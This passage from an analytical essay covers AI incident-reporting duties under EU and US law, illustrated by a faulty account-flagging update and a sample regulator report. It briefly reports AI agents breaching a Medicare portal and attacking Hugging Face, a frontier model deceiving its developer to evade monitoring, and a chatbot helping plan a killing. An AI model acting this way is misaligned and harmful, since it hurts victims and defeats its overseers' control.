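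The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also report every serious incident to the Commission, and inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights when an incident concerns those rights. These rules don't require anyone to tell the public or the people who lost their accounts.

### Article 73 and the postponed rules

Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026 but has almost no practical effect yet. Sources disagree about the start date. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives the August date, but the law firm Pinsent Masons counts incident reporting among the rules that the EU planned to delay.

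The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III. Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents, is in a later chapter, so its date did not move. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines those systems, is in the postponed part. Until 2 December 2027, no account-flagging system can be legally high-risk under Annex III, so its provider has nothing to report under Article 73. The deployer's duty to inform the provider is also postponed.

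No court has ruled on whether a benefits agency's fraud software is "high-risk" before Article 6 applies. The term could be read in its ordinary sense to include such software, but the exemption for older systems makes that reading difficult. It would be odd if the provider of an older system had to report incidents now, no longer had to from December 2027, and had to again after a redesign.

The guidance does not appear to be final either. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Mayer Brown's list of the guidelines the Commission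 had issued by that month included none on Article 73.

The draft is incomplete. Some lists are unfinished, and an explanation of how several reporting duties fit together is still to come. Operators can use the draft to prepare, but it will probably change. Spain's AI agency has its own guide to reporting serious incidents, described in Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*.

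### Other reporting duties and their clocks

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The data-protection authority | 72 hours after the operator becomes aware of a personal data breach |
| DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance | The financial supervisor | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware; an update within 72 hours of the first notice; a final report within a month of the latest update |
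| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | The national cybersecurity body | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notice |
| AI Act, Article 55 | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone's life is in imminent danger |
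| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | State authorities | 72 hours |

The GDPR's reporting duty covers security breaches that destroy, lose, alter or expose personal data. A wrongful flag usually falls outside it, because the operator has drawn a false conclusion from data that nobody lost or stole. The flag may break the GDPR's rules on accuracy or automated decisions, but it doesn't trigger the 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator. A leak of case files normally does, and so does a reviewer reading a former partner's messages, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the operator must also tell the people affected. A failed update could count as a breach too if it deleted users' messages as well as blocking their access.

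DORA is the law most likely to apply to a failed account-flagging system, because it covers unplanned events that disrupt a financial firm's services, even when no one attacked the firm. An incident is generally major if it affects a critical service and crosses two of six thresholds. It crosses one if, for example, it lasts more than 24 hours, affects at least two EU countries, or costs the firm more than €100,000. A bank that wrongly freezes thousands of accounts can easily cross two thresholds, but one that wrongly closes a few hundred over several months may cross none.

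NIS2 also has thresholds, but wrongful flags on large social platforms will rarely reach them. An incident that limits a platform's availability counts as significant when it affects more than 5% of its EU users or more than one million of them, whichever is fewer.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Foo reports in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) that the Commission's definition covers very advanced models that could have a significant impact on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The law only requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity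 breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A fault in an AI company's account-flagging software normally isn't a failure of the model it sells, but the two can overlap. If the company uses its own systemic-risk model to decide on bans, and the model starts banning people of one nationality, the company may well have to report it. The company might also have to report if its monitoring missed a user and its chatbot then helped him plan a killing, because the model's answers may have contributed to the death.

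California's **SB 53** and New York's **RAISE Act** are aimed at disasters involving frontier models, the most powerful kind. SB 53's "critical safety incidents" include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They also include a model injuring or killing someone after its developer loses control of it. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people, so a missed flag with similar consequences would probably not qualify. The RAISE Act has a similar list. SB 53 might cover one unusual case, in which a frontier model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

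*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California and New York have since adopted their own requirements. None of these laws is mainly about people who lose their accounts.

### A faulty update in four countries

Suppose an operator installs an update to its flagging system in France, Germany, Italy and Spain at 9 a.m. on Monday, 6 March 2028. By 10 a.m. on Tuesday the system has wrongly suspended 40,000 accounts without human review. An alarm sounds, and the manager on duty sees that the update caused the suspensions. The operator built the system itself and first used it in January 2028, after the postponed AI Act rules began to apply. Nobody lost or leaked any data.

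| Duty | Social platform | Bank | Gig-work platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | None; moderation is normally not high-risk | None; fraud and money-laundering checks are normally not high-risk | Probably a report by Thursday, 9 March |
| DORA | Doesn't apply | First notice by 10 a.m. on Wednesday at the latest | Doesn't apply |
| GDPR breach notice | None, as no data was lost or exposed | None, for the same reason | None, for the same reason |
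| NIS2 | None if the platform has more than 800,000 EU users | DORA takes its place | Probably none |
| Article 55, SB 53, RAISE Act | None | None | None |
| Telling account holders | A statement of reasons for each suspension | Prompt notice of the incident and of what the bank is doing about it | Written reasons for each suspension |

The gig-work platform's system is high-risk because it helps decide whether people can work. Software suspended the drivers without a human decision, which the Platform Work Directive forbids. The loss of income for 40,000 people should satisfy even the draft's narrow reading of fundamental rights. Because the same practice affected four countries at once, it probably also counts as a widespread infringement, which must be reported within two days.

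The weakest step is counting drivers' interest in fair access to work as a "collective interest". The draft defines collective interests as those a group of people share, but its examples are public health, the environment and democratic institutions. If the drivers' interest doesn't count, the limit becomes 15 days, or 22 March. A careful operator would send a short report by Thursday anyway. The report goes to the authorities in all four countries, or to the AI Office alone if the platform built the system on its own general-purpose model.

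If the platform had bought the software, it would have had to inform the vendor by 10 a.m. on Wednesday. If it emailed the vendor on Tuesday and got no reply for 24 hours, it would have until the end of Thursday to file the report itself, even though it might not know how the system works internally.

The bank has even less time. The incident is major because payment accounts are a critical service and the failure lasted 25 hours and affected four countries. Once the bank concludes that the incident is major, it has four hours to report it. The 24-hour limit still applies if the bank spends all of Tuesday deciding.

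The social platform does not have to report its 40,000 mistakes promptly to any regulator. The reversals will eventually appear in the complaint figures it publishes under the Digital Services Act, mixed with millions of others. The Commission can demand information from a very large platform, but it first has to learn of the mistakes, perhaps from the news. This is a gap, because a fencing coach who sells lessons through her account can lose as much income as a driver, yet the law treats the two failures quite differently.

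A benefits agency's case would be closer to the gig-work platform's. An EU agency whose system made tens of thousands of false fraud findings, as Michigan's MiDAS did, would almost certainly have a serious incident to report. But if the system was already in use in December 2027 and its design did not change after that, the agency would have until August 2030 to comply.

### The delay between discovery and report

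Nearly all these deadlines run from when the operator becomes aware of the failure, so an operator that doesn't monitor its system can go for months without missing one. The draft guidance doesn't define awareness. European data-protection authorities consider a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data. By that standard, the operator in the example became aware on Tuesday morning, when the manager saw what had happened, not days later when engineers found the faulty line of code.

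American health-privacy rules close part of this loophole by treating a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. Under a similar rule, Michigan's unemployment agency could hardly have claimed ignorance after April 2014, when a judge blamed a "glitch" in its software.

OpenAI discovered a 2026 breach of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but was late to tell Australia. An AI agent, software that carries out tasks by itself, caused the breach. Account flagging was not involved, but the reasons for prompt reporting are the same. The portal's operator can't fix the security hole or warn patients until it knows about the breach.

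Breach laws often put the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data. Under Australia's scheme, an organisation that suspects a serious breach of its own data generally has up to 30 days to assess it, and must then notify people as soon as practicable. A company whose agent has broken into someone else's system may have no such duty, even if it learns of the breach first. Vendors of flagging software can be in a similar position. If a vendor discovers that an update has skewed the fraud scores it sells to thirty banks, it should ring the banks that day, and its contracts with them should require this.

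The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also involved AI agents rather than account flags. It took place from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) write that OpenAI disclosed the incident to both the AI Office and the public. They consider it reportable under the AI Act but warn that future incidents may not be. By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

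An operator should record when the failure began, when someone first noticed a sign of it, when someone with authority understood it, and when the report went out. A long delay before anyone noticed a sign means the monitoring is poor, while a long delay between understanding the failure and reporting it usually means that managers or lawyers were arguing about it, which more monitoring won't fix.

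### What to put in the report

The Commission's draft template has five sections, starting with administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. Because reports come in stages, act legal would expect a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. An operator can write the stage at the top of the report.

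The gig-work platform's first report could be as short as this:

> This is our initial report, sent at 3 p.m. on Tuesday 7 March 2028. Since 9 a.m. on Monday, version 4.2 of our fraud-detection system has wrongly suspended about 40,000 drivers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. No person reviewed the suspensions. We noticed at 10 a.m. today. We believe that this version misreads trips with more than one stop, but we have not confirmed this. We have saved the faulty version and all its logs. We will return to version 4.1 and restore the accounts at 3.30 p.m. We do not yet know whether any drivers suffered harm beyond lost income, or whether some groups were affected more than others. We will send an update by Friday. Our contact is available at any hour on the number below.

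The report gives the authority enough information to act, separates what the platform knows from what it suspects, and gives notice of the change to the system before it happens. It omits drivers' names, which the authority doesn't need at this stage.

The final report should add:

- the confirmed cause, and why testing did not catch it;
- the number of people affected in each country, with error rates for different groups;
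- how long accounts stayed suspended, including the longest cases as well as the average;
- how many accounts the platform has restored, and how much it has paid in compensation;
- any referrals, fraud warnings or other records about these people that it sent to outsiders, and whether it has corrected them;
- similar failures in the past;
- what the platform has changed, and how it will tell whether the change works.

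Drivers need to know that the mistake was the company's, that their accounts work again, when they will be paid for the lost days and whether anything remains on their records. The platform should tell everyone affected, including people who never complained. A driver could not use a notice that mentions only "a technical issue affecting some users" to prove to his landlord that he did nothing wrong.

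A public statement should give at least the number of people affected, the dates, the countries, the general cause and a way to complain. Without these details, outsiders can't tell one large failure from many ordinary mistakes, as happened with Meta's bans in 2025.

### Shared definitions and public databases

If one country counts suspended accounts and another counts complaints, nobody can add up their reports. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, is meant to solve this. It has 29 criteria, only some of them mandatory, including what happened, how severe the harm was, who suffered it, and what the system does. The framework itself is voluntary, but the European Commission intends to align reporting under the AI Act with it where possible.

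The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, in which a system leads to harm, from an AI hazard, in which it could have. If, before installing the ride-hailing company's map, engineers notice that it is missing the bridge closure, they have found a hazard. Article 73 doesn't cover hazards, which is a pity because other operators can learn as much from near misses as from failures.

The OECD's definitions also cover more kinds of harm than the AI Act's. Its definition of an ordinary AI incident includes harm to communities and breaches of laws that protect labour rights. But a rights violation counts as a serious incident only if the violation itself is "serious", and the Commission wants to interpret the AI Act as setting a similar condition.

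Public databases help engineers learn from past failures, which is a different purpose from that of reports to regulators. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group news articles and other accounts of the same event. The OECD's monitor uses software to collect incidents from the news. For example, an engineer about to install a fraud detector can look up MiDAS and learn not to average wages over a quarter.

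These databases can't show how common flagging failures are because they depend largely on journalists, who are more likely to cover a famous company, a lawsuit or a shocking story. An unnoticed fall in recall gets no coverage until something terrible happens, such as an attack, and reports then focus on the attack. The number of entries can also rise because newspapers have become more interested in AI. Summaries may repeat one side's claims from a lawsuit, so readers should check the original sources before relying on an entry.

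Regulators could publish short, anonymous accounts of confirmed failures a few months after each report, with the cause and the remedy. These would add information that journalists can't get. Article 73 doesn't require regulators to publish them, but if they don't, a bank in Milan won't learn from the same mistake at a bank in Madrid.

### Wide or narrow reporting duties

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* points out that proposals for AI incident reporting have different goals and sometimes conflicting designs. For example, a regulator needs names and evidence to punish careless operators, but needs people to admit their mistakes if everyone is to learn from them.

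The best argument for a wide duty to report is that no operator sees the whole pattern. Suppose a vendor's update causes each of thirty banks to freeze 200 innocent customers' accounts. Each bank may see this as a temporary rise in errors. A supervisor who received all thirty reports would see 6,000 frozen accounts with one cause. A wide duty also makes it harder to hide a failure by calling it minor, since the operator no longer decides which failures matter.

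However, officials have to read the reports. Suppose a country has 500 operators and each finds and reports 40 faults a year that wrongly flagged someone. At three hours per report, the resulting 20,000 reports would take 60,000 hours to read, or the work of about 42 officials at 1,440 hours a year each. If one report in 200 concerns a serious failure, the officials would be looking for 100 serious cases among 19,900 minor ones, the same problem reviewers face when most of the flags in their queue are false.

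A wide duty to report can also make operators more defensive. If every report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit, lawyers will write the reports and engineers will avoid putting doubts on paper. Some managers may decide not to measure error rates, because they would have to report what they found. A narrow duty causes less of this, but it lets operators argue about whether an incident meets the threshold. For example, an operator with 40,000 wrongful suspensions can spend the two days it has to report them debating whether drivers have "collective interests".

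Aviation offers a partial model for encouraging people to report failures. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots also have a personal reason to be candid because mistakes like the ones they report can kill them. Platform managers would probably need more pressure to report failures, since a bad update doesn't put their own accounts at risk.

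A sensible system would require all five kinds of operator to report within days any failure that wrongly cut off many people or seriously harmed even one. They would report smaller faults in a one-page quarterly return with counts, causes and reversal rates. In the example, 500 operators would send 2,000 returns a year. One official spending half an hour on each could read them all and still have time to call the thirty banks. Near misses could go to a confidential channel like NASA's.

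The law could also stop courts from treating a prompt report as an admission of fault, while keeping the underlying records available to people who sue, so that an operator couldn't use a report to shield itself from claims by drivers it had suspended. A regulator should punish a late or missing report more severely than an honest account of a mistake, or operators will learn that they are better off saying nothing.

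Nobody can yet test these ideas against experience with Article 73, because it will produce hardly any reports on account flagging before December 2027. The Commission has time to define "large scale", decide when an operator becomes aware of a failure, and clarify that an operator may stop the harm first if it has saved the evidence.
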